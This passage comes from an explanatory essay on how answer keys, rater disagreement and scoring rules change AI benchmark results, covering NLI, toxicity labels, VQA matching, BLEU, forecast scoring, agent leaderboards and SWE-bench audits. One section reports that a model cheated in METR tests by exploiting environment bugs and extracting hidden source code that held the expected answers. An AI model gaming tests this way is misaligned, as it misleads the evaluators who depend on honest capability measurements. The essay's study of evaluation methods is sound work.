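If raters disagreed only because of random slips, their answers would cluster around a single value as more of them took part. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowd workers, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. For example, if a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, she is certainly outside and certainly not in her living room, but may or may not have brown hair.

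The researchers removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. They also rescaled each worker's ratings, since some people use the ends of a slider more than others. The final dataset had 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

For every pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which they would expect if there were one true answer and raters scattered around it. The other could combine several bell curves. They then checked which model better predicted the ten set-aside ratings. For most pairs the two did equally well. Where they differed, the model with several curves nearly always did better, which means that the raters fell into distinct groups and the same groups appeared in the set-aside ratings.

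Random slips are therefore a poor explanation for those pairs. But a stable group of raters can still be wrong. If a third of raters misunderstood a word, they would also produce a second peak, and it would reappear however many people took part. The instructions were also deliberately short, so some raters may have been answering slightly different questions.

How the split affects the key depends on how the task defines a correct answer. Researchers in this field have mostly used an informal definition from 2006, under which an inference is valid if a person reading the first sentence would typically draw it. Some critics wanted a stricter definition that specified how much background knowledge a reader may use. Others replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people, and most later datasets took that approach. If the correct answer is what readers typically infer, and readers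 reliably fall into two groups, a key with one answer per item can't represent both groups.

### How far scores fall against individual opinions

Scoring a model against every individual label would also be unfair, because some labels are careless mistakes. Gordon and colleagues tried to remove these mistakes and keep the real disagreement. They scored models against each rater's *primary label*, the one the rater would give most often if they labeled the same item attentively many times.

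Their main example is a collection of 1.8 million online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, each labeled toxic or not by between four and ten people. It includes about 100,000 labels from raters who saw the same comment more than once. If a rater departs from their primary label with probability $f$, two of their answers to the same comment will differ with probability

$$r = 2f(1-f).$$

On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an $f$ of about 17.6%. Random slips pull a split towards 50–50, so removing them widens it. An observed split of 60–40 becomes

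$$\frac{0.6 - 0.176}{1 - 2 \times 0.176} \approx 0.65,$$

or about 65–35. The researchers then drew ten labels for each comment from the corrected split and compared the model's answer with each of them.

They first applied this to an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label and therefore gets a perfect score on an ordinary test.

| Task | Measure | Score against majority labels | Score against primary labels |
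|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 100% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 100% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small photographs | Accuracy | 100% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 100% | 99.7% |

A real toxicity classifier's AUC fell almost as far, from 0.973 to 0.726. Its recall dropped from 0.83 to 0.50, while its precision barely changed. The classifier predicted the majority's verdict very well, but for many comments that verdict was a poor guide to what individual people thought.

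The size of the fall is uncertain. Without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues had to estimate slips from patterns across raters. On the toxicity data, where they could try both methods, the imaginary classifier's AUC was 0.81 using these patterns and 0.73 using repeated labels. The credibility figure depends on the pattern method and on only 50 articles. Gordon and colleagues also checked their correction on 577 comments that some raters had labeled at least three times, treating each rater's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction removed 27% of the error in accuracy and 36% of the error in AUC.

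No classifier could exceed the imaginary classifier's accuracy, for the reason given by the formula for the ceiling. Its other scores are not upper limits, although Gordon and colleagues describe them that way. The real classifier's recall was slightly higher, at 0.499 against 0.494. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could also exceed the imaginary classifier's AUC of 0.73, because the imaginary classifier treats a comment that 51% of people object to the same as one that everybody objects to.

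### Three ways to keep disagreement in the score

An evaluator can ask the model for a probability for each label and compare these with the shares of raters who chose them. A common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D(h \,\|\, m) = \sum_k h_k \ln\frac{h_k}{m_k},$$

where $h_k$ is the share of human raters who chose label $k$ and $m_k$ is the probability that the model gave it. It is zero when the two match exactly and grows as they move apart.

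Suppose raters split 60–40 between "toxic" and "not toxic". A model that predicts 90–10 gets

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31,$$

while a model that predicts 45–55 gets about 0.05, which is much better. With the majority key, the order is reversed, because only the 90–10 model favors "toxic". A model that gives "toxic" a probability of 100% gets an infinite penalty if even one rater disagrees.

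With few raters, the observed split is unreliable. If the population splits 60–40, a model that predicts exactly that split will still score about 0.12 on average against random panels of five. Chance adds the same amount on average to every model's score, so it does not favor any model. Careless labels do more harm because they make the observed split more even than people's real opinions, which favors models that predict splits closer to even.

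Gordon and colleagues object that many systems have to make a single decision, such as whether to remove a comment from a website. Even if a model reproduces a 60–40 split perfectly, at least 40% of people will disagree with the decision. The divergence therefore suits a model that reports what people think, while agreement with individual raters suits one that makes decisions for them.

Evaluators can also report a separate score for each group of raters. Suppose model X agrees with group 1 on 90% of comments and with group 2 on 60%, while model Y agrees with group 1 on 82% and with group 2 on 76%. If 70% of the raters belong to group 1, X leads by 81% to about 80% overall, but the overall score doesn't show how poorly X matches group 2's judgments. If group 2 made up more than a third of the raters, Y would lead, so an evaluator can reverse the ranking by recruiting a different mix of raters.

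The evaluator therefore has to say whose judgment counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) criticizes majority voting for making this choice by default and overriding the labels of minority groups. It proposes that developers resolve disagreements explicitly, as if they were choosing a jury. The method is for training models, but the makers of an answer key face the same choice.

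Developers do not always have a panel that matches their users. Högberg and colleagues note that 40 contractors supplied the preferences used to align a version of GPT-3. According to Högberg and colleagues, the researchers who hired the contractors warned that this group did not represent everyone the model would affect. Högberg and colleagues recommend claiming only *situated reliability*, meaning that a model is reliable in a stated context. "Agrees with 82% of labels from these contractors" is a narrower claim than "82% accurate" and is easier to defend.

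### Keeping the variation or settling on one answer

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that researchers should stop treating differences between annotators' labels as noise to minimize. The usual practice assumes that every item has a ground truth, so it neglects sincere disagreement, subjective tasks and questions with several plausible answers. Plank argues that this affects data, models and evaluation, and lists public datasets that have kept the individual labels. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites earlier research on the benefits of recording disagreement, which can improve models' performance, bring out minority views and expose ambiguous tasks.

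It also makes sense to at least store every label, since anyone can then calculate a majority later, and the individual labels can't be recovered if only the majority is kept.

Scoring a model against all the experts' answers is harder to defend when the question has a factual answer. Suppose a biopsy confirms a tumor that 20% of radiologists missed. A model that gives the tumor a probability of 80% gets the best possible divergence because it matches the radiologists exactly, while a model that is 99% sure does worse. The evaluator would be rewarding the first model for predicting the radiologists' mistakes. It would be better to use the biopsy result as the single reference answer.

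When no independent test, such as a biopsy, can settle the right answer, someone has to decide. Yeadon and colleagues did this for 237 solutions to physics questions. Physicists labeled 174 of them, and two language models debated and labeled all of them. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. On the solutions labeled by both sides, the physicists and the models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 79.3% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. When both named the first false step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected from random guessing.

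The lead author decided the labels of 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning, the group that mattered most to the study. A single adjudicated key can therefore depend heavily on one person in the hardest cases, which is a reason to publish which labels were contested. Adjudication is still not arbitrary here, because another physicist can check whether a step is false. A ruling on the disputed joke cannot be checked this way, so a single reference answer would mostly reflect the adjudicator's own values.

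### When one rater would accept two answers

A rater may think that two labels are both reasonable and pick one only because the form requires it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the choice of a *judge model*, a language model that grades other models' answers. Evaluators usually have human raters give a single label to each item, then choose the judge whose labels best match theirs.

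Single labels don't show which other labels a rater would also accept, and the evaluator may need to know this. Suppose 30% of raters label a comment "toxic" and 70% label it "not toxic". The share who consider "toxic" reasonable could be anything from 30%, if nobody who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", to 100%, if all of them would. A website that wants to remove whatever most people could reasonably call toxic needs to know that share.

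The same gap can make a good judge look bad. For example, people and a judge model might both find either label reasonable for many comments, but people tend to write "not toxic" and the judge tends to write "toxic". The judge will then seem to disagree with people although it shares their view, while a judge that never considers "toxic" reasonable will seem to agree with them.

Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by how well it matched single labels could yield one up to 31% worse than their own method would. In a toxicity task from an earlier version of the paper, which covered eight models, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When Guerdan and colleagues allowed for raters who would accept both labels, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent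 with people's.

The researchers did not ask people which labels they would accept. The existing datasets contained only single labels, so the researchers assumed how often a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and tried a range of rates based on how the judge models behaved. The example therefore shows that a ranking can change if a plausible share of those raters would have accepted both labels, but it does not establish that Mistral Small is the better judge of toxicity.

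The evidence for differences between the judge models is firmer, because the researchers asked each model for both a single label and every label it found reasonable. When rating the fluency of summaries, some models that chose the negative label also accepted the positive one about 10% of the time, while others did so 53% of the time. Even if people accept only the label they choose, rankings could still go wrong, because the judge models sometimes accepted both labels.

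Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option, with clear instructions to use it when both labels are reasonable. If the task cannot be made that explicit, raters can mark every label they would accept, though this takes more effort. An evaluator who already has thousands of single labels can still use them. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, collecting both a single label and all acceptable labels for 100 items, then using these to adjust the rest, worked almost as well as having all acceptable labels for every item.

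## How the scoring rule decides which answers count as right

A model can give the right answer and still get no marks because its wording or spelling differs from the reference. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a test question that shows a jet on a runway and asks which airline it belongs to. A model answered "Air France", but the reference answer was "Airfrance", without a space. The scoring program compared the two as strings of characters, so the model got no marks.

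### Accepted answers

The reference answer $k$ and the scoring rule together define a set of *accepted answers*, which are the ones that get full marks:

$$A(k, \text{rule}) = \{\,a : \text{rule}(a,k) = 1\,\}.$$

Two evaluators who use the same key with different scoring rules accept different answers. In the airline example, an evaluator could fix the problem by adding "Air France" to the key as a second reference answer or by making the program ignore spaces. The second fix also changes which answers count as right on every other item.

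The strictest common rule for short text is *exact match*, which gives a mark only if the answer and the reference are identical. Evaluators often *normalize* both strings first, for instance by converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation and articles. *Word overlap* gives partial marks, usually the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. *ANLS* counts the single-character edits needed to turn the answer into the reference, divides that number by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1. An answer scores zero if the number of edits is at least half that length.

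Suppose the reference answer is "Air France", and the evaluator normalizes the text for every rule except the first.

| Answer | Exact match | Normalized exact match | Word overlap | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| air france. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Airfrance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The airline is Air France | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Not Air France | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The first three answers are right and the last is wrong, but none of the four rules separates the right answers from the wrong one. Both rules that give partial marks score "Not Air France" higher than "The airline is Air France".

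ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, counts a numeric answer as right if it is within 5% of the reference answer. If the reference answer is 40, anything from 38 to 42 counts as right. This seems reasonable for reading the height of a bar but too loose for a year, since the rule would accept any year from 1919 to 2121 if the reference answer were 2020.

A scoring rule can change the ranking of models that phrase their answers differently. Suppose model X is right on 90% of items but tends to write full sentences, so only 80% of its right answers match the reference. Model Y is right on 80% of items, and 95% of its right answers match. If no wrong answer is marked right, X scores 72% and Y scores 76%.

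Whether Y should win depends on what the answers are for. X's sentences are failures if the answers go to a program that requires a bare name, but not if they go to a person.

### An audit of short answers about images

Ye and colleagues measured how many right answers the official rules reject. They ran six models on six benchmarks of short questions about images, with instructions to reply in a single word or phrase. They then gave a language model more than 37,000 answers that the official rules had marked wrong and asked whether each meant the same as a reference answer. People reviewed 570 of these answers. The language model had accepted 95.5% of the answers that the reviewers considered acceptable, and the reviewers agreed with 97.6% of its acceptances. A second language model agreed with the first on 89.5% of the full set.

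On ST-VQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, between 28% and 48% of the answers marked wrong for four open-weight models were acceptable in meaning. Counting those answers as right raised the models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points.

| Model | ST-VQA | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 84.3 → 91.8 | 82.7 → 87.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 75.8 → 85.6 | 84.3 → 89.4 | 93.8 → 96.7 |
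| Gemma 3 | 71.6 → 82.4 | 76.6 → 82.8 | 87.4 → 89.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 70.2 → 78.7 | 84.0 → 87.4 | 91.9 → 94.8 |

The ranking of the four models changed on only two of the six benchmarks, and each time the only change was that InternVL3 and Llama 3.2, which were adjacent, swapped places. InternVL3 moved 0.1 points ahead on TextVQA, and Llama 3.2 moved 0.2 points ahead on DocVQA, so the official rules did not consistently favor either model.

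Ye and colleagues still warn against reading much into small gaps between models. The corrections on ST-VQA support this warning, because the largest and smallest differed by 3.3 points, more than twice the 1.4-point gap between the closest pair of models. Ye and colleagues compare that gap with the average correction, 9.2 points, which overstates the danger because a correction that was the same for every model would leave all the gaps unchanged.

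The audit could only raise scores, because it covered only answers marked wrong. Wrong answers already marked right, such as a misread number within the 5% allowance, stayed marked right. The audit also could not detect errors in the references, because the language model compared each answer with its reference without access to the image.

The official rules rejected some kinds of right answer far more often than others. Of the answers marked wrong, 39% were acceptable on questions that needed a list, 36% on questions that asked the model to read out text, and 21% on questions with a number, date or yes-or-no answer. On the machine-written half of ChartQA, where most answers are of this last kind, only 0% to 4% of the answers marked wrong were acceptable. A score of 85% there therefore represents a different amount of understanding from the same score on ST-VQA.

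Simple programs can recover some of the lost marks. Ye and colleagues accepted more forms of the reference answers, which recovered 1,767 rejected answers without taking away any marks the models already had. Removing phrases such as "The answer is" from the models' output recovered a few more, bringing the total to about 17% of the wrongly rejected answers. Most of the rest would need a rule that recognizes paraphrases, such as a judge model.

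### Translations that resemble the reference

A sentence has many good translations, so exact match is a poor way to score them. For years, researchers relied on BLEU, a score introduced in 2002. It calculates what share of the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in a system's translation also appear in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and multiplies the result by a factor below 1 if the translation is shorter than the reference. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) points out that BLEU was designed to allow several references, but most evaluators had only one because references are expensive.

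When each sentence has only one reference translation, the translator's style affects the scores. Human translators often keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, which produces slightly unnatural text known as *translationese*. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell suspected that such references favored systems that translate in the same way (*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, 2020). They had linguists rewrite the German references in the English–German test from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) as much as possible without changing the meaning.

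They then scored three systems against both versions. The first system had learned only from sentences paired with their translations. The other two had also used ordinary German text, which makes translations sound more natural. One used it to edit its output afterwards, and the other used it as extra training material.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, original references | BLEU, rewritten references |
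|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With extra German training text | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

BLEU ranked the system that people liked least first when it used the original references, but it matched the human ranking when it used the rewritten ones. Corrected mistakes cannot explain the change, because people rated both sets of references highly. BLEU scores a translation by how closely its wording matches the reference, and the two sets word the same meaning differently.

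The 0.2-point gaps with the rewritten references are very small, so this table would be weak evidence on its own. The results for all 22 systems in the 2019 competition show a similar but less dramatic effect. The Kendall correlation between BLEU and human ratings rose from 0.72 with the original references to 0.79 with the rewritten ones. Facebook's system, which people rated highest, ranked sixth among the best seven with the original references and first with the rewritten ones.

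Freitag and colleagues also looked at which four-word sequences (counting punctuation as words) in the output of Facebook's system matched the references and so raised its score. With the original references, the most common match was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. With the rewritten references, the most common matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

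Human raters scored the rewritten references slightly lower for accuracy than the originals, at 81.8 out of 100 against 85.3. Freitag and colleagues suspect this is partly because a literal translation is easier to check. The rewritten references still produced the better ranking. Picking the best-rated reference for each sentence may therefore not produce the best answer key, because that also depends on the scoring rule.

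Learned scores such as COMET, which use neural networks to compare the meanings of sentences instead of their words, have since displaced BLEU. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) reports that they now dominate and that WMT's comparisons have repeatedly confirmed their advantage. Reference translations are still useful, however. The bibliography of *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) lists WMT's 2022 report, which has "Stop using BLEU" in its title, and its 2025 report, whose title ends with "references still help".

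### Which forecast is better?

When answers are numbers, evaluators can score the size of the error instead of marking each answer right or wrong, but they still have to choose how to measure it. Suppose a quantity turns out to be 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 on five occasions, and one forecaster always predicts 3 while another always predicts 1. The forecaster who predicts 1 has the lower mean absolute error (2 versus 3.2), but the one who predicts 3 has the lower mean squared error (16 versus 20).

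| Forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 |

The forecast of 3 has the lower squared error, but the forecast of 1 has the lower absolute error. Both scores use the same outcomes, so the ranking changes only because of the scoring rule.

The reason is that the two rules reward different summaries of the same outcomes. For any forecast $x$ and outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$ with mean $\bar{y}$,

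$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x-y_i)^2 = (x-\bar{y})^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2.$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the best forecast under squared error is the mean, which is 3. Under absolute error it is the median, which is 1. Raising the forecast slightly above 1 increases four of the errors and reduces only one, each by the same amount. Exact match rewards the most common outcome, which here is also 1. That forecast would score 80%, while 3 would score zero.

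Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that it is meaningless to ask for "a forecast" and choose the scoring rule afterwards. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset whose value is usually low but occasionally jumps. A statistician knew exactly how the simulation worked and forecast the mean for each day. An optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. In this table, *relative error* is the absolute error divided by the forecast, and lower scores are better.

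| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the rule in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist beats her on relative error, although the pessimist and the optimist know nothing about the day in question. She loses because she reports the mean, which neither rule rewards. The median on any given day is less than half the mean, and when she knows she will be scored on absolute error, she reports the median and wins.

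Gneiting therefore recommends that evaluators either announce the scoring rule in advance or say which summary they want, such as the mean or the median. If they name a summary, they should use a rule that is *consistent* for it, meaning that no other forecast has a better expected score than that summary. Some summaries have no such rule, including conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance of the average loss in the worst cases.

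In the simulation, the best-informed forecaster scores best under each of these rules as long as she knows which one applies. There is therefore still a fact about who knows more, even when the rankings conflict. They conflict because evaluators did not tell forecasters which rule applied but scored their answers as if they had.

### The same numbers as noisy measurements

Now suppose the five numbers are measurements of one quantity, whose true value is 3, rather than separate outcomes. The measurement errors are −2, −2, −2, −2 and 8, which average zero. The forecast of 3 is now exactly right. It still has the lower squared error, but the forecast of 1 still has the lower absolute error, so an evaluator who uses absolute error picks the wrong forecast.

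Squared error gets the order right for a general reason. Write each measurement as $m = \theta + \varepsilon$, where $\theta$ is the true value and $\varepsilon$ is noise with an average of zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,(x-m)^2 = (x-\theta)^2 - 2(x-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] = (x-\theta)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

The noise adds the same amount to every forecast's score, so it cancels when we compare two forecasts. In the example it adds 16, so the forecast of 3 scores 0 + 16 and the forecast of 1 scores 4 + 16.

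Absolute error can prefer the worse of two forecasts of a single true value, even when the measurement noise averages zero. It rewards forecasting the median of the measurements, and noise with an average of zero can still have a median far from zero. Symmetric noise would not cause this problem, but measurement errors are often lopsided.

This problem is unavoidable in finance when investors forecast an asset's *variance*, a measure of how widely its price might move, because nobody can observe the true variance on a given day, even afterwards. Researchers use the square of the day's return as a proxy, which is very noisy but right on average. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2007) calls a scoring rule *robust* if it ranks any two forecasts in the same order using the true variance or any such proxy. The noise in the proxy must average zero whatever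 the forecasters could have known when they made their forecasts.

Many researchers had chosen absolute error and similar rules so that a few extreme days would not dominate the results. Patton shows that these rules can lead them to select the worse forecast. Across the nine scoring rules he examined from earlier research, the forecast that scored best ranged from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it, even with normally distributed returns. He thinks this explains why earlier studies that used several rules kept finding different forecasts to be best.

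Squared error is not the only robust rule. According to *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021), Patton proved that it is the only one that depends on nothing but the difference between the forecast and the true value. Another robust rule, QLIKE, gives a forecast $x$ a score of

$$\ln x + \frac{m}{x},$$

where lower is better. Averaging over the measurements replaces $m$ with the true value, so noise does not affect the order here either. In the example, the forecast of 3 scores 2.10 and the forecast of 1 scores 3.00, with or without the noise.

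Two robust rules can still rank forecasts differently. If the true value is 3, a forecast of 1.5 scores better than a forecast of 5 on squared error (2.25 against 4, where lower is better). The forecast of 5 scores better on QLIKE (2.21 against 2.41) because QLIKE penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) cites later work by Patton showing that the ranking of imperfect forecasts may depend on the scoring rule. A robust rule prevents noise from changing the order, but the evaluator still has to decide which kind of error is worse.

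No robust scoring rule helps if the errors in the reference answers do not average to zero. Suppose the radiologists who supply the reference answers for bone age tend to overestimate it by a year. A tool that also tends to overestimate it by a year would then have a lower squared error than a perfectly accurate one.

An evaluator with a spread of numbers therefore needs to know where the spread comes from. An answer of 1 is a good forecast of the quantity's median if the quantity itself varies, but it is wrong if the spread comes from the measurements.

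### Should cheating count as success?

Tests in which a model carries out a task, such as writing software, need a rule for which ways of completing the task count as success. METR, an organization that tests the capabilities of AI models, needed such a rule in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

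GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task does not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
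| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

All three figures come from the same attempts at the same tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 270 hours, which would put it far ahead of the two Claude models' published figures, but a fair comparison would have to count their cheating as success too.

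Counting cheating as success overstates what a model can do, because a model can find the expected answer without being able to work it out. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts can also overstate ability. Suppose a model tries ten tasks, solves four, fails two and cheats on four that it could not have solved. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, which matches what it can do, but 80% if cheating counts as success and 67% if the four attempts are discarded.

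In METR's case, discarding the attempts also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend led METR to believe that the model was not far beyond the best existing models, which is a reason to distrust the highest figure.

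### When the software applies a different rule

METR knew which rules it was comparing, but evaluators can also apply a rule that nobody chose when their scoring software does something unexpected. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) rechecked the published records of two leaderboards for AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) without rerunning the agents.

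One of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), includes a test in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models with two *scaffolds* (the programs that connect a model to its tools), one made for this test and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involved the booking database, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower, which suggested that general-purpose agents are worse at this job.

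The software graded a conversation only when it ended in certain ways, for instance when the simulated customer sent a stop signal. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and quit before that happened. As a result, the software graded only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the specialized scaffold, and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu applied the test's own rule to the ungraded conversations, the general scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, closing the gap with the specialized scaffold. The regrading also reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise comparisons among the two scaffolds' 27 runs.

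In most of these rescued conversations, the right outcome was to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also have passed. On tasks that required a change to the database, the general scaffold's success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. Still, the specialized scaffold had received credit in the same way, so it was unfair to deny it to the general one. The evidence for individual models is weaker. The general scaffold still trailed for seven of the nine models, compared with eight before, and many of the remaining gaps are too small to be reliable.

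The other leaderboard, for τ²-bench, lets people regrade old conversations with newer software. Its maintainers announced one update to the grading of banking tasks and warned that scores from before and after it were not comparable. The update moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Separately, the software misread the type of four files about telecom tasks and rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed them without a warning.

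These cases differ from a choice between two reasonable standards, such as squared and absolute error, because the evaluators had already stated the rule and the software failed to apply it. Regrading the HAL conversations showed what the scores should have been under that rule.

HAL's maintainers reproduced Liu's findings about their leaderboard within five weeks. They left the old scores in place but added a note that the general scaffold's results are a lower bound and not directly comparable with the other scaffold's. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of attempts the software graded. Readers who saw "30% accuracy, 51% graded" would have known to look further before comparing the two scaffolds.

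## Grading open-ended work with tests, rubrics and judge models

There are many ways to fix a bug, advise a worried parent or argue a legal case, so an evaluator can't list every acceptable answer in advance. Evaluators instead run tests on the answer, mark it against a *rubric* (a written list of criteria), have a judge model grade it, or have people vote between two answers. Someone still has to supply the tests, rubric, judge model or votes that replace the answer key.

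| Method | What replaces the reference answer | Who supplies it | Good answers it can reject | Bad answers it can accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Programs that check the submitted code | Usually the developers who fixed the original bug | Working code that differs from their fix | Code that fails in cases they did not test |
| Rubric | Criteria worth points | Usually experts | Answers with merits nobody listed | Answers with mistakes nobody listed |
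| Judge model | A reference answer, or what the model itself would answer | The evaluator, or the judge's developer | Right answers that the reference omits or the judge gets wrong | Mistakes that the judge would also make |
| Votes | The voters' taste | Whoever votes | Correct but unappealing answers | Appealing but wrong answers |

Let $A$ be the share of a model's answers that are good, $r$ the share of its good answers that the method rejects, and $w$ the share of its bad answers that the method accepts. Then

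$$\text{measured success rate} = A(1-r) + (1-A)w.$$

Suppose a grading method rejects a share $r$ of good answers and accepts a share $w$ of bad ones. If 60% of a model's answers are good, $r$ is 10% and $w$ is 20%, the model scores 62%. A better model, with 65% good answers, scores 65.5% at the same error rates. As with errors in an answer key, the models stay in the right order when $r$ and $w$ are the same for every model and add up to less than 1. But if the method accepted only 5% of the better model's bad answers, that model would score about 60% and fall behind.

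### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench takes its problems from bugs and feature requests that developers of open-source Python projects have already resolved. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The evaluator then runs tests hidden from the model. Some check that the patch resolves the issue, others check that it breaks nothing else, and the patch must pass them all. The developers wrote these tests to accompany their own fix, known as the *gold patch*.

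In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed sound, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

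In 49 of these, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct patch could lack. One issue was a request for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to support *type hints*, programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests run.

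In another 26 problems, the tests checked for things not requested in the description. For one mathematics library, the original developers fixed three issues at once and the tests covered all three, but the model was told about only one. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems. These were problems that a model often failed, which are more likely to be faulty, as with Humanity's Last Exam. Across the whole benchmark, at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are flawed. The true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362, although o3 could at least pass their tests reliably.

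Flawed tests can also favor a model that has seen the original fix during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. The full test has 500 problems, so these 31 account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6 points by which the top score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI also probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their gold patches from memory.

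OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built in a similar way. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the test), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

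A model can still pass a "broken" task. About 30 of the 200 broken tasks had tests that were too weak, which makes a task easier to pass. The other 170 or so had tests that were too strict, or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. The best model passed 80.3% of all tasks and failed only about 144, so it must have passed at least about 26 of those 170, whether by guessing what the tests required, working it out from the surrounding code or having memorized it.

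This may also explain why another audit found fewer faults. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent check of the whole set and estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The OpenAI researchers' figure falls to about 23% if we leave out the tasks with weak tests.

### Tests that accept broken code

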